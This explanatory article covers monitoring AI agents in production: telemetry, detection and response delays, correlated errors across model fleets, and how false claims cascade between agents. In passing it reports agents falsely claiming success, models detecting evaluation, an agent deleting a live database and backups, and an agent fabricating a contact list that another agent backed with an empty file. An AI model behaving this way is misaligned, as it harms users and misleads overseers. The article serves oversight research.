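# Monitoring AI agents in operation: early-warning signals and the spread of repeated errors

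## What it means to monitor an AI agent

Monitoring an AI agent means collecting data about what the agent does during real work to notice when something has gone wrong. The practice and most of its vocabulary come from the monitoring of websites and databases, which engineers have done for decades. An agent can break, which is how websites mostly fail, but it can also fail in a newer way, by making a bad decision and carrying it out without a technical error. Companies now let agents issue payments, change bookings and edit files thousands of times a day.

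### An agent at work

An agent is a language model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, breaks the loop into steps: the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the software tools available to it, observes the result, and repeats. The model only produces outputs such as text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns those outputs into actions and feeds the results back to the model.

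An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order and finds that the customer paid $80 and received the lamp nine days ago. It fetches the refund policy, which allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. It checks the customer's identity, instructs the payment system to return the $80, and sends a confirmation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, uses a very similar example with a $100 limit on the refund.

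A tool call is a request the agent makes to outside software, and the agent made five in the lamp example. A run is everything from the customer's message to the final confirmation. The shop will probably have more than one copy of the agent working, and on a busy afternoon a few hundred might be dealing with different customers at once, usually with the same model, instructions and tools. The shop's fleet is all the copies working at a given time.

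### Testing, monitoring and observability

Before release, the shop will test the agent by giving it invented requests and checking what it does against criteria the team has set. Mistakes in these tests don't harm customers, and the team can repeat thousands of tests after every change. Anthropic concedes that invented requests may not look like real ones, in which case good scores create false confidence.

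An agent can also handle the same request differently on two occasions, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it is reliable. If an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives another reason not to rely on tests alone. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

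Monitoring starts when the customers are real. It shows how the agent actually behaves, and it can catch problems that nobody thought to put in a test. But it is reactive, since a customer may meet the problem before the company does, and it has no answer key, because nobody has marked the day's refunds right or wrong. (Teams also go on running tests after launch, for instance to check a new version of the model. What separates the two activities is whose requests the agent is handling.)

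How much each activity catches in practice is not well established. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of incidents in only one live agent system, where thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of failure, though they stopped 87% from recurring. The evidence for monitoring is also thin. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented an approach or a tool. Only nine of those 78 had evaluated it in live production, and 45 reported no formal evaluation.

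Telemetry is the data that a running system sends out about itself. A monitor is a rule, a statistic or a model that reads telemetry and raises an alert or blocks an action. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introductory guide of an open-source project for collecting such data, divides telemetry into metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as refunds per hour. A log is a timestamped message about an event, such as a line recording that the payment system refunded $80 at 14:02. A trace is the linked record of every step in a run, and each step is called a span. Someone can use a trace to follow the refund for the lamp from the customer's first message, through the policy lookup, to the payment.

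Observability is how well someone can work out from a system's records what it did and why, including when they ask questions nobody foresaw. OpenTelemetry's practical test is whether developers can find the cause of a novel problem without first adding more recording. A monitor that counts refunds per hour tracks something the shop chose in advance. If the count doubles, staff may need to know which version of the refund policy the agent had read, and they can find out only if the system was already recording that. An agent's records have to cover calls to the model and to its memory as well as tool calls, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out.

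### NIST's definition and its six categories

The NIST report comes closest to an official definition of post-deployment monitoring. "Post-deployment" is the period after an AI system has gone into at least partial working operation, so a trial with 1% of customers counts. "Monitoring" is any type of measurement, possibly continuous, such as tracking, evaluation or data collection. The definition covers the system and the components it directly interacts with, but not wider questions such as how fast the economy is adopting AI.

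Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with more than 250 participants. They sorted the material into six categories, each with a guiding question. The last column of the table below applies each question to the refund agent.

| Category | NIST's question | What the shop might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Whether the agent still grants the refunds it should and refuses the others |
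| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Whether the agent is available, and how fast it replies |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers can understand why the agent refused them |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether fraudsters are obtaining refunds |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether refunds follow consumer law |
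| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether the agent refuses some groups of customers more often than others |

NIST acknowledges that the categories overlap. It uses "operational" narrowly, to refer to infrastructure concerns: speed, downtime, consistent levels of service and the difficulty of gathering logs from many machines. An agent that sent payments to the wrong people would pass operational monitoring if the service ran promptly and without interruption, and its mistakes would belong under functionality. In ordinary speech, monitoring an agent in operation covers both whether the service is running and whether the agent's decisions are right.

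### Why a healthy dashboard can hide wrong decisions

A dashboard is a screen that summarises a service's main metrics. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a 2016 chapter that is still a standard reference for engineers, recommends four metrics above all: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to full capacity.

Now suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, but the agent keeps reading an old copy of the policy. A customer asks for a refund on day 20, and the agent grants it. The order and policy lookups work, and the payment system sends the money and returns HTTP status 200, the standard web code for success. All four of Google's metrics look normal. The payment system checks whether it can make a payment but doesn't check the refund policy, so it gives the same reply whether or not the customer is entitled to the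 refund.

An AI agent can fail technically or make a wrong decision. In a technical failure, a component crashes, times out or returns an error code, and ordinary server monitoring will usually detect it. A wrong decision can occur even when every component works.

Even before AI agents, software could report success when it had done the wrong thing. Google counted a success code with the wrong content as an error, and warned that only end-to-end tests can detect it. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always put the black shoes in the basket when a customer clicks on them. A check for that error is easy to write, but whether a refund was right may depend on the policy, a photograph of the item and what the customer said, and a person might need several minutes to decide.

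A mistake can also start in a service the agent uses. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four versions of a search to the same commercial web service, and all four came back with status 200 and no error message. The version with the right spelling and format, which asked for vice-presidents at companies within a certain range of sizes, returned 28,417 records. Writing "vice_president" instead of the service's term, "vp", returned none. Putting a hyphen in the size range instead of the expected comma returned 160,884, exactly as many as leaving the size range out, so the service had apparently ignored it. An agent can't tell this from any field in the reply. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on replies that look successful but don't answer the request, and agents with no safeguard gave wrong answers 74.0% of the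 time.

The shop can't rely on the agent's own report either. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) points out that an agent may stop before the task is done, raise no error and still answer fluently. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents report success when the state of the system shows otherwise. In simulated customer service where only the agent could operate the tools, such false reports accounted for 45–48% of failures. In a telecoms setting where the simulated customer could act too, they accounted for 3%. The rate depends heavily on the set-up, so a company would have to measure its own.

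Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript of a run, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. If an agent tells a customer that an $80 refund is on its way, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the money has left the shop's account. A monitor that reads only the agent's messages will miss any mismatch between the two. Agents in operation have reportedly taken wrong actions and made false statements. Digital Today reports an IBM executive's account of a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) describes an airline assistant that confirmed a return flight while the refund record showed the whole ticket cancelled.

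### Before, during and after

A monitor can act at three moments: before an action is carried out, during the run, or after the run has ended.

A check before the action reviews what the agent proposes to do, then allows it, rejects it or sends it to a person. The shop might hold every refund above $100 until an employee approves it. Only a check at this stage can prevent the first wrong refund. However, every customer has to wait for the check, and it can use only the proposal and whatever else is known at that point.

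During the run, a monitor can follow an action as it happens, or compare the state of the system before and after each step. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, includes both. Its check during an action can interrupt that action, for example when costs pass a limit. Its check between steps cannot stop the action just completed, but it can prevent the next one. A harness can also intervene on what a tool returns. In the experiments on misleading replies, a harness that withheld the suspect value cut wrong answers to 1.7% by getting agents to decline to answer, so the customer would still not have the right number.

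After the run, a monitor has the full record, including the outcome. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by language models, makes the same division and describes checks after execution as a way to judge the outcome and explain its cause. For the refund agent, a reviewer can now compare the trace with the policy in force that day, or a statistic can reveal an odd pattern across hundreds of runs, but the money has already been paid out.

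The most important moment to check an agent depends on what it is about to do. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, recommends stronger controls when the stakes are high and when an action is hard to undo. It classes financial transactions and sent messages as irreversible. The refund agent makes a payment and sends a message in every successful run, so the shop has good reason to add a check before the payment. Looking up an order changes nothing, so reviewing it later is probably enough. The paper also recommends checks at several points, because no single control catches every kind of failure.

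### Detection delay and response delay

Two intervals describe how well monitoring works. Detection delay is the time from the first faulty action until a person or system recognises the fault. Response delay is the time between recognising the fault and stopping it.

Suppose the agent grants its first refund under the outdated policy at 9:00. At 15:00 an accountant notices that refunds are running high and finds the cause, and at 15:40 an engineer switches the agent off. The detection delay is six hours and the response delay is 40 minutes. If a monitor had correctly flagged the refunds at 11:00 but nobody had read the alert until 15:00, the detection delay would have been two hours and the response delay four hours and 40 minutes. The shop loses the same amount either way, but in the first case it needs a better monitor, while in the second it needs somebody to read the alerts.

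It can be hard to tell when an error began. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an outdated memory record at step 3 of a run that shows up as a failure only at step 18. Someone who measures from the visible failure will underestimate the detection delay and may leave the earlier wrong actions uncorrected. Finding the true start usually means going back through the company's records, if it kept them.

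## How one fault is repeated across thousands of interactions

Suppose the shop's refund agent handles 20,000 requests a day and normally gets 1% of them wrong, or 200 a day. Then the shop shortens its refund limit from 30 days to 14, but the agent keeps applying the old limit. About 2% of requests fall between the two limits, so the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 3%, or 600 wrong decisions a day.

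### How the extra errors add up

Each hour, a fault adds errors equal to the number of interactions multiplied by the rise in the error rate. This goes on until someone has noticed the fault and stopped it, which takes the detection delay plus the response delay. So:

extra errors = interactions per hour × added error rate × (detection delay + response delay)

The shop's agent handles about 833 requests an hour, 2% of which is just under 17. The last column below assumes that every extra error costs the shop an $80 refund it can't get back.

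| Time from first faulty refund until someone stops the fault | Extra errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 17 | about $1,300 |
| 1 day | 400 | $32,000 |
| 14 days | 5,600 | $448,000 |

An hour's delay leads to the same number of refunds whether it comes in noticing the fault or in switching the agent off, but shortening the longer delay usually saves more. If the shop takes 14 days to notice the fault and four hours to switch the agent off, cutting the four hours to one prevents 50 refunds, while noticing a week earlier prevents 2,800. Google Cloud's advice on ranking risks also adds the time taken to detect a problem to the time taken to repair it, to work out how long users are unhappy. It then considers how often such problems occur and how badly they affect users.

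The relation assumes steady traffic and a fault that affects all of it. If only some requests go through the faulty version, the number of errors falls in proportion. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on testing new software on a small share of users, gives the example of a version that fails 20% of the time but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. If only 5% of the shop's requests went to an agent with the old policy, there would be 20 extra errors a day instead of 400.

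People may also respond more slowly as a fault spreads. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that review teams are small and can't expand quickly in an emergency. If automatic monitors flag hundreds of cases at once, people take longer to review them, while the agents keep working at machine speed.

Harm depends on more than the number of errors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its reach, such as the number of accounts it can affect. It then reduces the severity by the share the company can recover, which is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If the shop caught half of its wrong refunds in time and could cancel 80% of those, it would recover 40% of the money.

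Agents increasingly take actions that need this kind of recovery. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for directly editing files, running code or making financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. Some actions do all their damage the first time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents, includes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The relation is meant for small errors that repeat, so it is of little use in a case like that.

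### Shared faults

The refund agent repeats its mistake because every copy reads the same policy file. This is a shared fault, meaning a fault in something many runs have in common, so that they fail together. A shared fault could also be an ambiguous sentence in the prompt, a model's misreading of dates written with the day first, or a flaw in a tool, like the web search in the previous section that ignored a hyphenated size range. A hundred human clerks might also get the new refund policy wrong, but some would have read the announcement and others would ask a colleague. Copies of one agent don't vary in this way unless somebody designs them to.

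*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the case where agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. It distinguishes this from cascades, in which one agent passes its error to the next. The refund agents all make the same mistake without exchanging any messages.

Shared faults often begin when something changes. In Google's experience, new program versions and new settings trigger most incidents. The shop's fault fits this pattern loosely, since it began on the day the policy changed, but it happened because the agent's copy of the policy was not updated.

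### How far a bad day can be from the average

A fault shared across runs doesn't necessarily change the average number of errors, but it can greatly change how much the number varies from day to day. Let *n* be the number of runs in a day and *p* the probability that a run goes wrong. The expected number of errors is *np*, or 200 for the shop before the policy change, whether or not the runs tend to fail together.

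For the variation, a further quantity is needed: *r*, the correlation between runs. If *r* is 0, learning that one run has failed gives no information about any other. If *r* is 1, the runs all succeed or all fail. Each run contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total. Each run also forms a pair with each of the *n* − 1 others, and each of these *n*(*n* − 1) pairings contributes *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). Adding the two parts gives:

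variance of the number of errors = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, roughly measures how far a typical day's error count is from the average. With 20,000 runs and a 1% error rate, it is about 14 when *r* is 0, so the shop would have between 160 and 240 errors on nearly every day. When *r* is 0.1, it is about 629.

A count can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 629 around an average of 200 must mean many days with few errors and a few days with very many. For instance, a shop with no errors on ten days out of eleven and 2,200 on the eleventh would average 200 a day, with a correlation very close to 0.1. If it hired enough reviewers for 200 errors a day, they would have nothing to do on the first ten days and could handle only 200 of the 2,200 errors on the eleventh.

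The value 0.1 is only an illustration, and a company would have to estimate its own *r* from its daily counts. Much smaller correlations also matter, because the formula multiplies *r* by almost 20,000. At *r* = 0.001, which nobody would notice by comparing a few pairs of runs, the standard deviation is about 64.

Handling more requests doesn't solve the problem either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of an average over many agents into a part that shrinks as agents are added and a part that stays the same. Because of the constant part, the daily error *rate* at *r* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points whether the shop handles 20,000 requests a day or two million.

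### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If the fault is in the model, one remedy is to use a model from another company, either to replace the first or to check it. This works to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models answering 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models answering 12,032. In the third, 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, in 1,800 pairings. Because any two good models will agree on many right answers, the researchers compared each pair of leaderboard models only on questions that both got wrong. The two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the 71-model dataset, where random picking would give 33%, and 42% of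 the time in the 349-model dataset, where it would give 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more on both leaderboards, and so did models with the same architecture, where the data included it. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A buyer who picks the two best models may therefore get less variety than expected, even if they come from different companies.

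Whether 60% agreement is surprising depends on the baseline. Comparing it with random picking assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting, which they rarely are. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that there is no neutral way to say models agree "too much", because the verdict depends on the baseline and on which models and questions are sampled. This is a fair objection to calling the agreement excessive, but it matters less to a company that wants one model to catch another's mistakes, because the second model will miss a shared mistake whatever its cause.

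Several newer studies directly measure the correlation between models' errors on the same question. The *r* in the shop's daily count is slightly different because it concerns errors with different customers, but the same factor, 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, can be used here. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the effective number of models, which is the number of fully independent models that would give an equally reliable average.

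Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models on 568 questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers to questions about quantities that can only be estimated, using 15 open-weight models.

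| Study | Models compared | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built from five open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers, each pair from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
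| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from the same model | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The tasks differ too much to compare the rows closely, but every group's effective size is far below its nominal size. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Hossain and colleagues also tested whether the overlap arises only because some questions are hard for everyone. After they adjusted for difficulty, using the weaker models' results, the correlation between pairs of leading models barely changed on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

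The last row of the table is the most directly relevant to the refund fleet. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that copies of a model tend to be wrong about the same questions and in the same direction, even though they don't influence one another. Once the question is fixed, their remaining errors are uncorrelated. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected without a shared bias. Letting the copies debate for three rounds brought their answers much closer together but left the shared error unchanged. If the shop ran the same agent three times on each request and took a vote, it would pay for three runs and gain little accuracy.

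### What this means for a second model

Suppose the shop adds a second model to check every decision, and the checker is also wrong on 3% of requests. If its errors were independent of the agent's, it would miss 3% of the agent's 600 daily errors, or 18, and catch the other 582. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models, it would miss about 57%, or 344. (The probability that the checker is wrong when the agent is wrong is 0.03 + 0.56 × 0.97.) The correlation comes from a different task, so the shop shouldn't expect this exact figure. It would be wrong to count on catching 582 errors a day, but catching more than 250 may well be worth the checker's price.

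Using the checker to measure how often the agent is wrong can also underestimate the error rate, because the checker marks the agent's answer as correct when both models make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

A checker that is less like the agent is less likely to repeat its errors, but it may also be less accurate. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right 66% of the time on the same questions, against 92% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Combining six leading models with five small ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, and a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time. A vote of only GPT-5.6, Claude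 Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time.

Larger panels have also fallen short in other studies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones, and the panel did not meaningfully beat its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model gave the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one was correct.

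Majority voting did better in an experiment with programs. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write the same program many times, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. Forty-eight versions passed an initial screen, and the researchers ran these on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Combining the versions in threes and taking the majority answer reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

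That is a real gain, but most of it seems to come from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, while no trio failed more than 419 times. At least one trio in twenty still failed exactly 419 times, which strongly suggests that programs in those trios shared a mistake.

Varying how a model does the task, rather than which model does it, has reduced repeated errors modestly. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated the same requirements into formal logic, either twice in the same language or once in each of two languages. Using two languages reduced the share of wrong pairs that were wrong in the same way from 25% to 22% on one benchmark and from 10% to 6% on another.

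Even a perfectly independent second model would not help with the shop's fault if it read the same policy file. Ross and colleagues showed how strongly shared false information can affect AI traders in a simulated stock market. Three different models, each tested separately, traded sensibly when the market commentary was harmless. The researchers then gave every trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the stated value of the share was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, prices ended up five to seven times further from the true value than in the baseline. Before paying for a second model, the shop should find out whether the fault is in the model. Simply comparing the delivery date with the current policy would catch all 400 extra errors.

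### Why the effects appear late

An agent can issue 400 wrong refunds a day for two weeks without anyone noticing, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. The first person with a reason to object may be the accountant who closes the month's books. If the agent were wrongly refusing refunds instead, the shop might not hear of it for weeks, because some customers would wait for a reply to their appeal before disputing the charge with their bank.

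The shop can fail to notice even errors that annoy people. Suppose the fault hurts customers, and one in fifty of those affected by any error complains. Complaints would rise from the usual four a day to 12, spread across a support team that answers thousands of messages. An employee who sees one of them will probably apologise, correct that case and move on.

Graphs of the whole service may not reveal errors at this scale. According to a 2018 ACM Queue article on the metrics that Google's engineers use, a graph of incoming requests keeps its usual daily curve while between 0.1% and 3% of requests fail. The refund agent's error rate is within that range before and after the policy change, and the payment system doesn't count these errors as failures.

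Meanwhile, later work builds on the wrong result. The agent might write in the customer's file that the order qualified for a refund, and the next run for that customer would start from this note. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs on long tasks, and in 74 of them the agent or its team had kept wrong information and used it again. Ordinary business records can also carry the error forward without any agent, as when a monthly report adds up the refunds as if each were due. By the time someone notices a problem, it may be several steps away from the policy file.

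### When repetition makes a fault easier to find

Repetition also makes a fault easier to find and correct. If a hundred clerks each make their own mistakes, the shop has a hundred small problems. The refund agent makes the same mistake 400 times a day, always on orders that arrived 15 to 30 days earlier. Anyone who groups the day's refunds by time since delivery will see the pattern, and replacing the policy file corrects every copy of the agent. The shop can then use the same grouping to list the refunds it paid by mistake.

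The programs that Ron and colleagues collected show this pattern. Their failures were concentrated in two of the 15 conditions in the specification, and many of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Google describes something similar with live traffic. A faulty version that receives 5% of requests is barely visible in the total error rate but obvious once engineers plot each version separately.

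Uniformity can also be beneficial. In the market simulation, more AI traders brought prices closer to the true value as long as their shared information was accurate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) warns against condemning the use of one algorithm everywhere through a quick analogy with farmers who plant a single crop and lose all of it. The paper is about decisions such as hiring and lending, but the warning also applies to AI agents. A shop that used five different agents would have five sets of faults to look for, and might give different answers to customers with identical cases.

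A shared fault is easy to find if the shop has many similar cases, has recorded what they have in common, and can tell a wrong decision from a right one. The refund fault meets these conditions as long as the records include delivery dates. If the agent had instead misjudged photographs of broken lamps, no column in the database would separate good decisions from bad, and somebody would have to look at the photographs.

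Detecting a fault also depends on how much the daily error count normally varies. An extra 400 errors a day is unmistakable when the standard deviation is 14, but it looks like an ordinary fluctuation when the standard deviation is 629 because other shared faults keep appearing and disappearing.

The shop also needs something to compare the agent's results with. If every copy of the agent gets the old policy, there is no unaffected group, so the shop can only compare this week with last week. Google calls such before-and-after comparisons risky because it is hard to separate the effect of the change from other things that happened in the same period. A sale that week, for example, could raise the number of legitimate refunds. A fault present from the first day is even harder to detect, because the shop has no earlier results without it.

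Correcting the policy file is easy and stops further wrong refunds, but it doesn't recover the 5,600 that the shop has already paid. The new file also reaches every copy of the agent at once, so a typing error in it would affect all 20,000 decisions the next day.

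## How an error passes from one agent to another

The copies of the refund agent in the previous section repeated one mistake, without needing to exchange messages, because they all read the same outdated policy file. In a cascade, one agent makes a mistake and other agents build on its output.

### From a mistake to apparent confirmation

Suppose the shop divides the refund work among three agents. A policy agent looks up the rules, a refund agent decides each case, and a records agent writes a summary for the customer's file. The policy agent opens an outdated web page and reports that customers have 30 days to ask for a refund, when the limit is now 14.

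The report becomes part of the refund agent's context, the text its model receives before producing the next output. The report doesn't show how old the page was, so the refund agent treats the 30 days like any other fact about the case. It grants a refund on day 20 and gives "within the 30-day limit" as the reason. The records agent shortens this to "shop policy: 30 days". A month later, the policy agent searches old files to settle a dispute and finds dozens that mention 30 days. These all go back to the same outdated page, even though they look like independent confirmations.

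AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, according to a 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of replying that there was no list. Every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for the list, while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

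Companies seldom connect agents to one another on purpose, according to the industry representatives Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026. The main exception is coding tools that start several helper agents at once. But agents working for different employees can still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. In AI Village, an error passed between agents through a shared file.

### A model of the spread

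*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes cascades with a model much like those used for epidemics. In this model, an agent has adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Giving a refund on day 20 counts as adopting the claim even if the agent never mentions the 30 days, but sending a message that rejects the claim does not.

The model needs three things:

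- *A*, a grid showing who reads whom. The entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads the output of agent *j*, and 0 if it doesn't.
- *β*, the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading one agent that has already adopted it.
- *δ*, the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round, whether by checking it, correcting itself or losing track of it.

If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*, then:

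*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *βa*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The first term covers an agent that already had the claim and kept it, and the second covers one that didn't have it and picked it up. The product (∏) is the probability that none of the agents it reads passes the claim on, assuming each does so independently. For example, if *β* = 0.37, an agent that reads two mistaken agents avoids the claim with probability 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%, and adopts it with probability of about 60%.

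While few agents have adopted the claim, the expected number of mistaken agents changes each round by a factor of roughly 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*), so it grows at first if *βρ*(*A*) is greater than *δ*.

The spectral radius of the grid, *ρ*(*A*), measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows with each step. If five agents all read each other, every output has four readers, and each of those has four readers, so the number of routes quadruples at each step and *ρ*(*A*) is 4. If four workers communicate only with a central agent, a message from the centre reaches four agents but a message from a worker reaches one. The number of routes then quadruples every two steps, or doubles per step on average, so *ρ*(*A*) is 2.

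For five agents that all read each other, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025. The growth factor is 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 4, or about 2.5, so one mistaken agent becomes about 2.5 after the first round. Growth then slows because there are only five agents to reach. The full equation gives about 3.9 mistaken agents after the second round and 4.6 after the third.

### Where the growth condition fails

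To estimate *β* and *δ*, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each arrangement. The table compares the growth factor calculated from their estimates with what they observed.

| Arrangement of five agents | *ρ*(*A*) | *β* | *δ* | Growth factor | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
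| All read each other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 2.46 | 98% |
| Four workers around a central agent | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 92% |

The chain clearly shows that the condition fails as a safety test. No agent reads the last agent's output, so every route ends and *ρ*(*A*) is 0. The codeword reached nearly every agent, even though a growth factor just below 1 suggests that the error should slowly die out. The condition detects only errors that multiply, but in a chain an error reaches about one more agent per round, which is enough to reach nearly all five agents in five rounds.

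The same problem affects any network without a loop. Xie and colleagues give no value of *ρ*(*A*) for their chain, though they call their criterion a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

If a network has a loop, *ρ*(*A*) is at least 1. The estimates of *β* were all far larger than those of *δ*, so any loop would satisfy the condition. In practice, the shop therefore learns little more from the condition than whether an agent's output can return to that agent. This is still useful to know, because a loop also allows an error to return as apparent confirmation.

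The estimates may not carry over to other settings. They come from agents repeating a codeword, which is not the same as relying on a false statement. Also, *β* is meant to describe how susceptible the agents are, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 depending on how the researchers connected them, so the shop couldn't apply a value from one arrangement to another.

### Planting an error in six frameworks

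Xie and colleagues also planted a meaningful error in systems built with six frameworks, which are ready-made programs for connecting agents. The error was a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source. Each system had three or four agents. LangChain and MetaGPT arranged them in a chain, CrewAI and LangGraph put one agent in charge of the others, and AutoGen and CAMEL used a group conversation.

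In five frameworks every agent adopted the error, and in LangChain an average of 89.2% did. Several systems included an agent assigned to review the work, but this didn't stop the spread. In the group conversations, the error reached every agent within three steps.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error that began with the agent in charge reached every agent in both CrewAI and LangGraph, while one that began with a worker reached an average of 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. If a team can closely check only one agent, the obvious choice is the one that instructs the others.

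In this experiment, the researchers put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent is supposed to follow. The full adoption therefore shows how far an error can spread once an agent has accepted it, but not how often agents accept errors. When the researchers instead inserted a false claim plainly into an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final result in most settings, although in one setting it did so 46.7% of the time.

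### Tracing each claim

Xie and colleagues propose a defence that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims and where each came from. It lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the defence returns the message to the sender for rewriting, along with the conflicting evidence. It can label an uncertain claim as unverified and pass it on, or check it against outside evidence first.

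In tests that included deliberate attacks, asking each agent to review its own message before sending it kept the error out of the final result in 32% of runs. The version of the defence that used the fewest resources raised this to 89%, and the strictest version raised it to 94%. The strictest version used about 58,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process) for each usable, error-free result, compared with about 13,000 for self-review. It also took 218 seconds, compared with 92 for self-review.

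Blocking messages was essential to the defence. When the checks ran but no messages were held back, only 3% of runs ended free of the error, compared with 2% with no defence. But blocking too much can stop the agents from producing usable results. Two rival methods kept the error out of more than three-quarters of runs, but only 11% and 16% of their runs ended with a result that was both usable and free of the error.

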